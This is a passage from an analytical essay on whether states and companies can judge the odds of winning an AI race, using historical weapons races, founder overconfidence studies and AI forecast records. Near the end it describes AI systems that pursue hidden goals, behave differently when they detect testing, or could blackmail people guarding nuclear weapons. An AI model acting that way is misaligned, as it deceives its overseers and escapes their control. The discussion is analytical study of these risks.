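Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same concern about misjudgement. In her contribution to the collection, she argues that the long period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union's uncertainty about each other contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten the period of uncertainty,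 provided governments could track that progress through published test results and developers' use of computing power. Once AGI existed, it might also help leaders predict how an opponent would interpret their actions.

Her argument depends heavily on the assumption that governments and competing companies will be open enough for each to follow the others' progress, though she admits that a state that reveals its work may lose out to one that hides it. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to increase secrecy. If they are right, faster progress could leave governments with less time to interpret worse information. Brundage's evidence about shorter testing periods suggests that speed has drawbacks even when companies publish their results.

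Openness would help where two sides disagree about who is stronger, but it also can't remove every motive for war. Fearon's earlier work showed that a state may attack because it correctly foresees its own decline. If China could see that the United States was six months from a decisive lead, that knowledge would make an attack more tempting. Kreps is therefore most persuasive about a race in which no decisive lead is coming. If one is coming, Mueller's worry about what a frightened rival might do applies even when the rival understands the situation perfectly.

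The table gives the direction in which each difference should move the discount, compared with a leader's forecast of a war.

| Difference from a war | Effect on the discount |
|---|---|
| No enemy opposes the engineering | Smaller for technical progress |
| Developers can test models before the next step | Smaller for being first, little changed for control |
| Many small decisions replace one large one | Smaller if developers reassess the total risk, larger if they don't |
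| Several companies and states compete | Larger for any one company and for safety, smaller for the United States being first |
| Leads are hard to measure and easy to lose | Larger for a lead being decisive |
| No agreed event marks victory | Larger for a lead being decisive |
| Much of the harm falls on outsiders | Larger for judgements that the risk is acceptable |
| A catastrophic failure may be final | Larger for keeping control |
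| Rivals can steal, sabotage, blockade or attack | About as large as in war for rivals holding back |

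## Weapons that were expected to bring quick victory

Anyone who claims they can win an AI race safely must believe that being first will be decisive. Strategists have believed the same about earlier technologies. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* observes that wars often start when an attacker thinks it can win quickly and easily, often with a new technology that its enemy doesn't yet have. Most of its examples ended badly, although it acknowledges that attackers do sometimes win quickly. The successes need as much attention as the failures, because failures alone can't show what makes a new weapon succeed.

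### Strategic bombing

In *The Command of the Air* (1921), the Italian officer Giulio Douhet forecast that bombers would win wars within days. He imagined an air force of about a thousand planes in 50 units. Each unit could destroy everything in a circle 500 metres across, and the whole force could destroy 500 targets in ten days. A single unit would drop about 20 tons of high explosive, incendiaries and poison gas on the centre of a city. After several cities had been bombed this way, terrified civilians would rise up and demand peace before their army had mobilised. Douhet thought anti-aircraft guns were a waste of money and that fighters would do badly against large, heavily armed planes flying in formation. He expected the country that prepared first to win quickly and with the fewest losses, at least until others followed its example.

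Those figures imply about 10,000 tons of bombs. The Allies dropped almost 2.7 million tons in Europe during the Second World War, about 270 times as much, and Germany fought on until armies overran it. Staff from an official American inquiry went into Germany to inspect factories, collect records and question surviving leaders about what the bombing had achieved. The inquiry's summary reports appear in Air University Press's *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987).

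Most bombs missed their targets. American crews had been very accurate in peacetime practice, but in combat they faced cloud, smoke and enemy fire. Only about 20 per cent of the bombs they aimed at precise targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The defenders were far more dangerous than Douhet expected. Like him, the Americans believed that well-armed bombers could fly deep into enemy territory without fighters to protect them. In October 1943 they sent 228 bombers to attack ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt. They lost 62, another 138 came back damaged, and the Americans did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

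German industry used the time to recover. An earlier raid had cut Schweinfurt's bearing output to 35 per cent of its previous level, but manufacturers moved production to scattered sites, drew on stocks and redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearing. The inquiry found no evidence that the raids had a measurable effect on essential war production. Aircraft makers also recovered, and the German air force accepted 39,807 planes in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942, even though early in 1944 the Allies hit every aircraft plant they knew of.

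The bombing did not cause an uprising either. Germans lost faith in victory and wanted the war to end, but most of them kept working. They lived in a police state and had no safe way to demand peace. Douhet had assumed that frightened people could make their government surrender.

Bombing worked much better in 1944. Long-range fighters now escorted the bombers and wore down the German air force, and the Allies turned to oil and railways, on which other industries depended. Even then, they had to keep bombing the same targets. German workers repeatedly restarted the synthetic oil plant at Leuna, and it took 22 raids over a year to hold its output to an average of 9 per cent of capacity.

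The inquiry concluded that air power had been decisive in Western Europe, and that by early 1945 Germany could have fought effectively for only a few more months. This supports Douhet's belief that controlling the air was important. But success took years, the Americans and British lost almost 160,000 airmen, and the Allies always planned to win by invading. Neither side dropped poison gas on cities, so the war did not test his forecast exactly.

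### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949. No other country has come as close to winning a race for a revolutionary weapon outright, and its monopoly ended sooner than almost anyone in Washington expected.

General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the atomic bomb, thought in September 1945 that the Soviet Union would need up to ten years to build one. In October he told Congress it would take five to 20 years, and in November his estimate was 15 to 20 if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. Gordin finds in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves knew that an organisation he ran controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he could see how badly the war had damaged Soviet industry. He did not allow for how much Stalin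 would take from an impoverished population to get a bomb. He also knew more than anyone about Soviet spying on the project, but seems to have left it out of his estimates.

Intelligence analysts did no better. In October 1946 they expected the Soviet Union to have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. After more study they settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, and they repeated that estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Steury (2005) remarks in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that their projections became more precise but less accurate.

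The analysts had good evidence against their own estimate. A chemical plant in eastern Germany was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviet Union, when the United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure, in such quantities, could only be for processing uranium, and it was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts instead trusted prewar geological surveys, which seemed to show that the Soviet Union had too little ore.

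After the test, the director of the CIA argued that his agency had been wrong by only a few months, according to the National Security Archive. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* had given mid-1950 as the earliest date when a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible", and his claim was roughly true of that date. But the date the estimate gave as most probable was almost four years too late.

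The monopoly also gave the United States surprisingly little power over the Soviet Union. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), drawing on the historian David Holloway, reports that Washington devised no clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions. Stalin expected threats and took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe so that the Americans would gain nothing by threatening him. He also had a spy in the bomb project, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and knew how few bombs the Americans had: nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948.

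More bombs might not have brought a quick victory. Harmon's *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (1949), which a military committee completed in May of that year, was the first systematic study of what an atomic attack would do to the Soviet Union. The committee considered an attack on 70 cities that might kill 2.7 million people, and did not think it would by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' hold on the population.

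The bomb was still useful for defence. In 1948 a draft of the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare* treated it as protection for Western Europe and warned that publicly questioning its use would alarm people there. That July, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, President Harry Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a warning, although they could not carry atomic bombs without modification. The blockade ended without a war, and fear of the bomb may have helped keep Soviet leaders cautious.

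The United States never tried to use its monopoly on the bomb to conquer or disarm the Soviet Union, so the case can't show what a more ruthless government might have achieved. But the committee's findings suggest that a preventive war would have been neither quick nor certain to succeed, and that the monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

### Precision weapons in Iraq

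By 2003 American forces had largely solved the accuracy problem that bomber crews could not solve in 1943. About two-thirds of the bombs and missiles they used in the invasion of Iraq were guided, up from less than a tenth in the 1991 Gulf War. Digital networks showed commanders where their units were and let them share targets quickly. Enthusiasts argued that speed and accuracy could replace large numbers of troops. According to Brookings, George W. Bush's administration hoped the "shock and awe" of precision strikes would lead to a "cakewalk".

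The conventional war in Iraq went much as its American planners had hoped. The invasion began on 20 March 2003, Baghdad fell on 9 April, and fewer than 150 Americans had died by the end of that month. Commanders planned to cut their force to about 30,000 by September, but in 2007 the United States had about 170,000 troops in Iraq, fighting insurgents and trying to contain a civil war. By the time US troops left in December 2011, nearly 4,500 American service members and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died.

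Better weapons were little help in creating the stable government that the Americans had expected in Iraq. A guided bomb can hit a chosen building, but the attacker has to know who is inside, and the insurgents wore no uniforms and lived among civilians. They used cheap roadside bombs. The occupation authorities had made it easier for them to recruit by disbanding the Iraqi army in May 2003, which left hundreds of thousands of men with military training out of work.

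### Three quick victories

In June 1866 Prussia went to war with Austria over the leadership of Germany. It won the decisive battle at Königgrätz on 3 July, and the war lasted seven weeks. Prussian soldiers had the needle gun, a rifle that loaded from the rear, which they could reload lying down and fire several times as fast as the Austrians could fire their muzzle-loaders. Prussia also brought up its armies on five railway lines, while Austria had one.

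But Austria had better artillery, and its generals wasted it by ordering massed bayonet charges. They had not changed their tactics after seeing the needle gun used two years earlier, when Austria and Prussia fought Denmark together. After Königgrätz, Prussia's chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, talked his king out of marching on Vienna. He wanted Austria out of German affairs and could get that without occupying the country.

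Prussia's lead in rifles was brief, since France had a better rifle by 1870. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) explains why such a lead can make a technology seem to favour attackers more than it does. When one state learns to exploit railways or tanks before the others, its attacks are more likely to succeed because the balance of power has shifted towards it. Once other states have learned to use the same technology, it may help defenders just as much.

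On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed about 300 Egyptian planes in a few hours, most of them on the ground. Douhet had recommended this kind of attack. Israel's pilots had rehearsed for years, its ground crews could rearm a plane in minutes, and it attacked just after Egypt's dawn patrols had landed. Its jets were not clearly better than Egypt's, and it took a big risk by keeping only about a dozen fighters at home. Its army then defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days. Egypt later built concrete shelters for its planes and installed Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, which shot down dozens of Israeli aircraft in 1973.

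Japan had tried something similar in December 1941. Within days it destroyed nearly all the Allied air power in the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. But according to the inquiry's Pacific report, published by Air University Press, Japan had no means of attacking the industry that sustained American air power. Its plan relied on the United States losing the will to fight, but the Americans built replacements.

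The Gulf War of 1991 is Aschenbrenner's own example. In 1996 the defence analyst Stephen Biddle examined why the coalition had lost so few soldiers and concluded that technology was only part of the reason. American tank crews had thermal sights that let them see through blowing sand, but the Iraqis also made bad mistakes. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, and the piles stopped no shells and showed the Americans where to aim. They also posted too few lookouts. In Biddle's computer simulations of one tank battle, American losses rose sharply if either the Iraqis avoided these mistakes or the Americans lost their technical advantages.

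US Marines with much older tanks also won easily. If Biddle is right, the coalition's technological lead would have helped it much less against a competent army.

The coalition also chose an aim it could achieve by defeating an army. It drove Iraq out of Kuwait and stopped, leaving Saddam Hussein in power. In 2003, American forces had better weapons and faced a weaker Iraqi army, but the war was far harder because they set out to replace the government.

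### What the successes had in common

| Case | Main aim | Time the opponent had to adapt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of Germany | Break its economy and will to fight | Years | Economic collapse, as armies closed in |
| Atomic monopoly | Protect Western Europe, with no clear plan for winning concessions | Four years | No attack on Western Europe, few concessions |
| Iraq, 2003 | A stable new government | Years after Baghdad fell | Quick conquest, then insurgency |
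| Prussia, 1866 | Austria out of German affairs | Seven weeks | Achieved |
| Israel, 1967 | Destroy Egypt's air force | Hours | Achieved |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Iraq out of Kuwait | Six weeks of war | Achieved |

The successful states had limited aims and gave their opponents little time to adapt. They also used their equipment skillfully, but so did the Americans who invaded Iraq in 2003, so skill seems necessary but not sufficient.

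Six famous cases can't supply a base rate. How long an opponent has to adapt also depends partly on how quickly it loses, and a war that ends in six days leaves it no time. Someone trying to predict a war needs to ask what the opponent will still have after the first attack. Germany had spare factory capacity in 1943, and the United States had its whole industry in 1941. Iraq had more than five months to prepare before the bombing began in 1991, but used them badly.

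### Fearon on nuclear deterrence

Using AI to impose a country's will on a nuclear power is an almost unlimited aim, and a few surviving nuclear weapons could be enough to defeat it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to change this.

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear state can destroy them even while it is losing on the battlefield. This is why the United States can't safely invade North Korea, even though North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the United States' population. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more.

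To escape this, a state would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or else stop nearly everything the rival launched. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores almost simultaneously. Suppose there are 100 targets and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying them all is

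0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

An attacker would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of success against each target to have a 90 per cent chance of complete success. Fearon doubts that even an advanced AI could estimate such odds reliably, because nobody can rehearse the whole attack against a real enemy.

The rival would also respond. It could build decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks or keep its missile submarines in a large lake, where enemy ships can't hunt them. Fearon cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from enough sensors to find every weapon may be beyond any computer.

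Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably and travel among decoys, and a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities in advance. Smugglers regularly get drugs across borders, and in 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Some of these countermeasures would be dangerous in themselves, so an attempt to escape nuclear deterrence could leave both countries less safe even if it failed.

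Fearon accepts that AI could help a country defeat a state without nuclear weapons, or take disputed territory that a nuclear rival did not consider vital. AI might also improve a first strike's odds of success until the rival caught up, or temporarily disable the rival's nuclear command with a cyberattack. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, though he suspects nuclear deterrence would then be among the lesser worries.

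### Whether superintelligence would be different in kind

Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence would produce a century of inventions in a few years. Austria faced one new rifle, which it had already seen, whereas a rival of the first country with superintelligence might face many new weapons at once without knowing what they were. The AI could also supply much of what earlier attackers lacked, by planning in more detail than any human staff, finding its own mistakes and designing the factories as well as the weapons. If so, Biddle's point about skill could favour the leading country.

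Fearon objects that if we credit AI with any power that physics allows, no policy could protect against it and there is little left to discuss. He proposes some limits. An AI can't predict which of two routes a general will choose if the general decides by tossing a coin in private, and it can't forecast events that depend on vast numbers of facts nobody has collected. It might design a superb drone, but a country would still need to build factories and train its armed forces to use the drone. These delays would give a rival some time, though perhaps not much if robots did most of the building.

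Douhet also thought history had become useless, writing that "clinging to the past will teach us nothing useful for the future". He was wrong about bombers, but people who said in 1945 that the atomic bomb had changed war were right. The bomb made great powers harder to conquer, so a technology can be fundamentally new without helping its first owner dominate. People who dismiss the failures because superintelligence will be unlike any earlier weapon can't cite the Gulf War as evidence for their side either.

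Tests of the particular tasks would tell us more about who is right than more impressive AI would, because Fearon's argument already allows for superintelligence. A navy could ask an AI to find its own missile submarines while their crews did everything they could to hide. Fearon's position would be much weaker if the AI found them all month after month, even after the crews changed their methods, and Aschenbrenner's would be much weaker if cheap decoys defeated it. An independent team could design attacks to test missile defences in the same way. It would also help to know how long AI-designed weapons take to reach the armed forces in large numbers, and whether a country with slightly older AI can counter them.

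Governments would probably keep the results secret, and success on each task would still not be a rehearsal of the complete attack. So a leader who is 90 per cent sure that superintelligence would be decisive against a nuclear rival is relying mostly on theory.

Leaders may be tempted to act on the theory anyway. Schneider's *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* describes war games in which players on the brink of nuclear war received a cyber weapon for attacking the enemy's nuclear command system. They were told that the extent and duration of its effects were unclear. Players hoping for a way out of the crisis ignored this uncertainty and overestimated the weapon, which made first strikes on nuclear forces more likely. Players who knew least about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to use the weapon.

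## Earlier technology races, business ventures and AI forecasts

A country could win an AI race without fighting anyone, so wars may be the wrong reference class. Other possible comparisons are governments racing to build new weapons, entrepreneurs staking their savings on beating competitors, and AI developers forecasting progress in their own field. If these people overestimated their chances as war leaders did, the case for discounting confidence about AI would no longer depend on the comparison with war. Some of them did, but others were too pessimistic.

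### The race against a German bomb

The scientists who pressed the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom. According to HistoryNet, Germany had also begun its uranium research two years before the United States, and had quickly rebuilt a damaged Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which it needed for a reactor. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939, urging him to act. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. In its most expensive year, the programme cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP.

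Germany never made a comparable effort. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) recounts that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. His armaments chief and his physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. Germany had therefore dropped out before the Americans achieved a chain reaction in their first reactor that December.

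They found out more than two years later. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014) explains that intelligence teams followed the advancing Allied armies through Europe to learn how close Germany was to a bomb. In November 1944, eight months before the first American bomb test, one team reached Strasbourg, where several leading German scientists had been working. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the physicist Samuel Goudsmit as saying that the scientists' papers proved Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research.

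The work continued anyway. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the project, resigned because there was no longer a German bomb to deter, and Belfield notes that no other scientist resigned for that reason. By then the war with Japan had given the government another use for the bomb, so continuing was not necessarily a misjudgement, but it shows that a crash programme can carry on after the original reason for it has gone.

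Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to begin, given what they knew. Even a modest chance of Hitler getting a bomb justified a large effort. The scientists overestimated Germany's progress, but they did not expect the race to be easy.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies concluded that December that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 they had cut their forecast for mid-1961 to between 140 and 200 launchers. In September 1961 they estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25, and the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) says that even this was somewhat high. Daniel Ellsberg,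 who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, later put the true figure at four, compared with about 40 American missiles, which means the United States had been trying to catch up when it was already well ahead.

The CIA mainly attributes the error to a lack of evidence. Its analysts knew a good deal about Soviet missile tests but very little about production or deployment. They would have preferred not to give numbers, but American defence planners needed some. The analysts reasoned, sensibly, that failing to find missile bases did not prove there were none. They then assumed that the Soviet Union would build about as many missiles as it could, because they would be so useful. Soviet leaders had actually decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better design. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and came closer to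 the truth, so the Americans' assumptions probably contributed substantially to the error.

Soviet boasting added to American overestimates of the Soviet missile force. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country was turning out missiles "like sausages". Some Americans also had an interest in believing him. The US Air Force, which operated America's ICBMs, often gave higher estimates than the CIA, while the Army often gave lower ones. The US State Department's September 1961 *National Intelligence Estimate* forecast 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, but the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and forecast about 250.

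### Overrating a rival

A leader who expects an easy war underrates the enemy. The Americans of 1942 and 1958 instead overrated their rivals and, in Moore and Healy's terms, placed themselves too low. American officials in 1958 were too confident that the Soviet Union was building missiles as fast as it could. Telling them to be less confident about their own position would have made their judgement worse.

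This kind of mistake can push a country into a race that its rival isn't running. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States builds superintelligence because it puts its own risk of causing a catastrophe at 10 per cent and the chance that China will otherwise cause one at 20 per cent. If the true chance for China were only 5 per cent, the United States should hold back, even if its estimate of its own risk were correct.

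A government can also make both mistakes at once. It might overestimate how fast a rival is moving, which makes racing seem necessary, and underestimate how hard the rival would fight to avoid losing, which makes racing seem safe. Both errors make the government more willing to race, so they don't cancel out.

Belfield offers two more examples. In the mid-1950s, American intelligence believed the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had 30 of its M-4 bombers in 1956 and never built more than 93. In the 1970s the Soviet Union made a similar mistake about biological weapons. The United States had already destroyed its own, but the Soviet Union assumed it would cheat on the treaty banning them and went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history.

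Belfield chose these examples to illustrate the mistake, so they do not provide a base rate. He also mentions cases of the opposite mistake, including the American belief that a Soviet atomic bomb was years off. When a reader objected that people might underrate their rivals just as often, Belfield agreed that his cases could not show which error was more common. He wanted them to prompt people to check whether they were really in a race.

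Checking a rival's abilities may be harder with AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can easily fake advances in AI and so lead others to chase abilities that nobody has. This is less of a problem for released models, because outsiders can test them, but it remains a problem for secret projects, which a government would fear most.

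Secrecy can also keep a mistaken race going. Officials threatened Rotblat with deportation to stop him telling his colleagues why he was leaving. Ellsberg thought secret reports had misled him, both because they were wrong and because seeing them made him feel he knew better than outsiders. An official who says that classified evidence proves China is racing may be right, but the missile gap is a reason to ask what the evidence shows. Analysts with photographs of a huge new data centre could still be guessing what its owners intend to do with it.

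### What new business owners expect

Companies are building the most advanced AI, and people who start companies are known for their optimism. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs’ Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. Most had started their firm, and most of the rest had bought one. They had good reason to think carefully about their chances, since two-thirds had invested at least $10,000 and the typical owner was working 60 hours a week or more.

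In the survey, owners rated the odds that their own business would succeed, on a scale from 0 to 10 chances in 10, then did the same for "any business like yours".

| Answer | Own business | Any similar business |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of success | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |
| At least 7 in 10 | 81% | 39% |
| 10 in 10 | 33% | 11% |

Earlier studies had found that between 50 and 71 per cent of businesses closed or changed hands within about five years. That makes the owners' average estimate of 8.1 look far too high, but the comparison is imperfect. The businesses that changed hands can include thriving ones, and the survey did not define success. The typical owner had also been in business for a year, so some of the weakest firms had already gone.

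The gap between the two columns is better evidence, because both questions left "success" equally vague. Sixty-eight per cent of the owners rated their own chances above those of similar businesses, and only 5 per cent rated them lower. A group of 183 owners gave similar businesses an even chance but were certain of their own success. Some may have had good reasons, but badly prepared owners were about as confident as well prepared ones. Cooper and colleagues looked at nine things that earlier research had linked to success, such as education, starting capital and experience of running a business. Together these explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in the odds that owners gave themselves.

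Cooper and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate the merits of a choice after making it, to reassure themselves that it was right. The survey can't confirm this, because it included nobody who had considered starting a business and decided not to. Optimists may instead be more likely to become owners, just as optimistic leaders are more likely to attack. Either explanation could apply to the people who run AI companies.

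Nearly half of these businesses were shops, which have far less money and expert advice than an AI company. Cooper and colleagues also note that high-technology firms seemed to survive more often than others. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how often AI companies will fail. It is more useful as a warning that outsiders may learn very little from an owner's confidence about how well prepared the business is.

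### Too many entrants

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo used a laboratory experiment to test whether confidence makes people start too many businesses, which a survey can't easily show. In each round, every player chose whether to enter a market without knowing how many others would. The market had room for a fixed number of successful entrants, who shared $50 according to their rank. Every other entrant lost $10, and anyone who stayed out neither gained nor lost.

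Suppose the market had room for four entrants. The top four would receive $20, $15, $10 and $5. If nine people entered, the five losers would lose $50 in total and the group would break even. With a tenth entrant, the group would lose $10 overall.

In Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, chance decided the players' ranks in some rounds, and in others their ranks depended on how well they later did on puzzles or a quiz. More people entered when skill mattered. Players could often see that the entrants as a group would lose money, but they expected to make a profit themselves. The effect was stronger among people who had volunteered after hearing that skill would affect their winnings. These volunteers seem to have forgotten that the others also thought they were good at quizzes, an error the researchers called reference group neglect.

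The head of an AI company could easily make the same error by counting on the skill of its engineers, who may be among the best in the world, and overlooking that its competitors' engineers are too.

In an experiment by Moore and colleagues, which Collins describes in *Overconfidence*, too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered markets that looked hard. This fits Moore and Healy's finding that people rank themselves too low on difficult tasks. Building frontier AI looks very hard, so talented people may wrongly stay out, but that doesn't make the people who do enter any better at judging their chances. Grieco and Hogarth explain excess entry without overconfidence. They argue, with support from an experiment, that people like to bet on uncertain outcomes in areas where they feel competent. A founder who feels competent in AI might therefore know that the odds were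 poor and still want to try.

### When poor odds are good enough

Starting a business may also be sensible even when it will probably fail. Suppose a founder invests $20,000 in a business that has a 30 per cent chance of returning $100,000 and otherwise returns nothing. The average return is 0.3 × $100,000 = $30,000, which is $10,000 more than the investment. A founder who puts the chance of success at 80 per cent is badly overconfident but still right to invest. Investing would be wrong only if the true chance were below 20 per cent.

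This works because the founder can lose only the $20,000. An investor can also back ten such businesses, so three successes more than pay for seven failures. Similar reasoning applies to being first in an AI race. A company that comes second may lose a lot of money, but its investors can afford the loss, and it may still have a profitable business.

It doesn't apply to losing control of superintelligence. The damage would not stop at the money invested, and nobody could spread the risk over ten separate attempts if the first failure might be the last. Suppose that success is worth one unit to the world and that a catastrophe would cost 100. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent, the expected value of going ahead is

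0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 100 ≈ +0.5.

If the chance is 2 per cent, it is

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 ≈ −1.0.

The founder could be wrong by 50 percentage points and still make a good decision, but here an error of one and a half points is enough to make the decision bad. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, and people who expect human extinction would choose a much larger one, which would leave even less room for error.

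### How forecasts of AI have turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The public expected much too little progress, and so did superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd finds that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

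Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard maths test, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, yet AI reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

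Other evaluations found smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent. The result was 40.7 per cent. The survey's median was also about right on a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low on a hacking test. Forecasters could therefore do well over a shorter period, and where they missed, they again underestimated progress. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

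Company leaders' forecasts look less accurate if they have to come true by their deadlines. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are too few to establish a success rate, especially when they were chosen for their prominence. The site also applies a stricter standard than Todd, counting a prediction that comes true nine months late as a miss, while he would consider it a fairly good forecast.

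The standard that matters depends on the decision. A nine-month delay should matter little to a government deciding whether to take advanced AI seriously, but it could decide who wins a race in which Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average.

Todd's results still count heavily against discounting every claim that developers make about future capabilities. Someone who did that in early 2025, because company leaders want to attract investors and tend to hype their products, would have ended up further from the truth. But the forecasts were not independent tests. Todd says many of his errors came from uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, so nearly everyone who had expected a slowdown was wrong about many things at once. If progress had been slower over those 18 months, the same leaders could have been the ones who looked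 foolish. People who always predict rapid progress will seem insightful when progress is rapid, whether or not they have any special insight.

The forecasts also concerned what AI would be able to do, and a developer can predict that correctly without knowing how to control the AI. Nobody has yet scored predictions about keeping control of superintelligence, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet. Faster progress may even make control harder, because planners lose three years of safety work if AI reaches a dangerous level three years earlier than they expected.

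Todd's scoring has little to do with decisive advantage either. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI became much more capable than expected without changing the economy more than expected. AI could affect military power differently, but a correct forecast of test scores does not show how quickly a country could turn AI capabilities into weapons, or whether a rival could counter those weapons.

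### Which record applies to which part of the claim

Business founders are a better reference class than war leaders for judging the belief that one will be first. Their record is a reason to substantially discount a company's claim that it will beat its rivals, because founders compare themselves too favourably with people much like themselves. It is weaker evidence against a government's expectation that its country will stay ahead, and the missile gap shows that such a government can also worry too much about falling behind. The AI forecasts help in judging how soon someone will build far more capable AI, but not who will build it. On timing, developers deserve more trust than their critics usually give them.

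The bomb race and the missile gap are mainly evidence about what rivals will do. They are a reason to doubt anyone who is certain that a rival is racing, and so to doubt the argument that abstaining is pointless. They provide little evidence, and less than wars do, about how a rival would react to losing a race it was trying to win, since Germany had decided against a crash programme in 1942 and the Soviet Union had chosen to deploy only a few of its first ICBMs.

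None of these records tests whether a lead in AI would be decisive, so the history of new weapons is still the closest evidence. On control, the business owners are only a cautionary example, because their confidence did not depend on how well they had prepared. If AI developers are similar, an outsider will learn more by examining their safety work than by asking how confident they are in it.

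## Whether racers can judge and limit the danger of losing control

A state can lose a war, or suffer ruinous losses in winning one, but its own weapons rarely turn on it. The closest parallel to losing control of an AI may be a hired army that rebels. When Carthage failed to pay its mercenaries in full after a war with Rome ended in 241 BC, they rebelled and came close to destroying it. But the Carthaginians knew what the mercenaries wanted and could raise other troops to fight them. The developer of a superintelligence might not know its system's goals, and would have nothing stronger to send against it.

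A nuclear weapon also does nothing until people decide to use it. Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence would be militarily valuable partly because it could act without waiting for people. A government that removed this independence to make the system safer would give up some of the advantage it was racing for.

Developers can't be sure what goal a system has by watching how it behaves in training. Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards a system for what it does, and that many goals can produce the same behaviour. A system that aims to help its users and one that aims only for a high score may act alike until the two goals call for different actions. Some systems can also tell when people are testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result.

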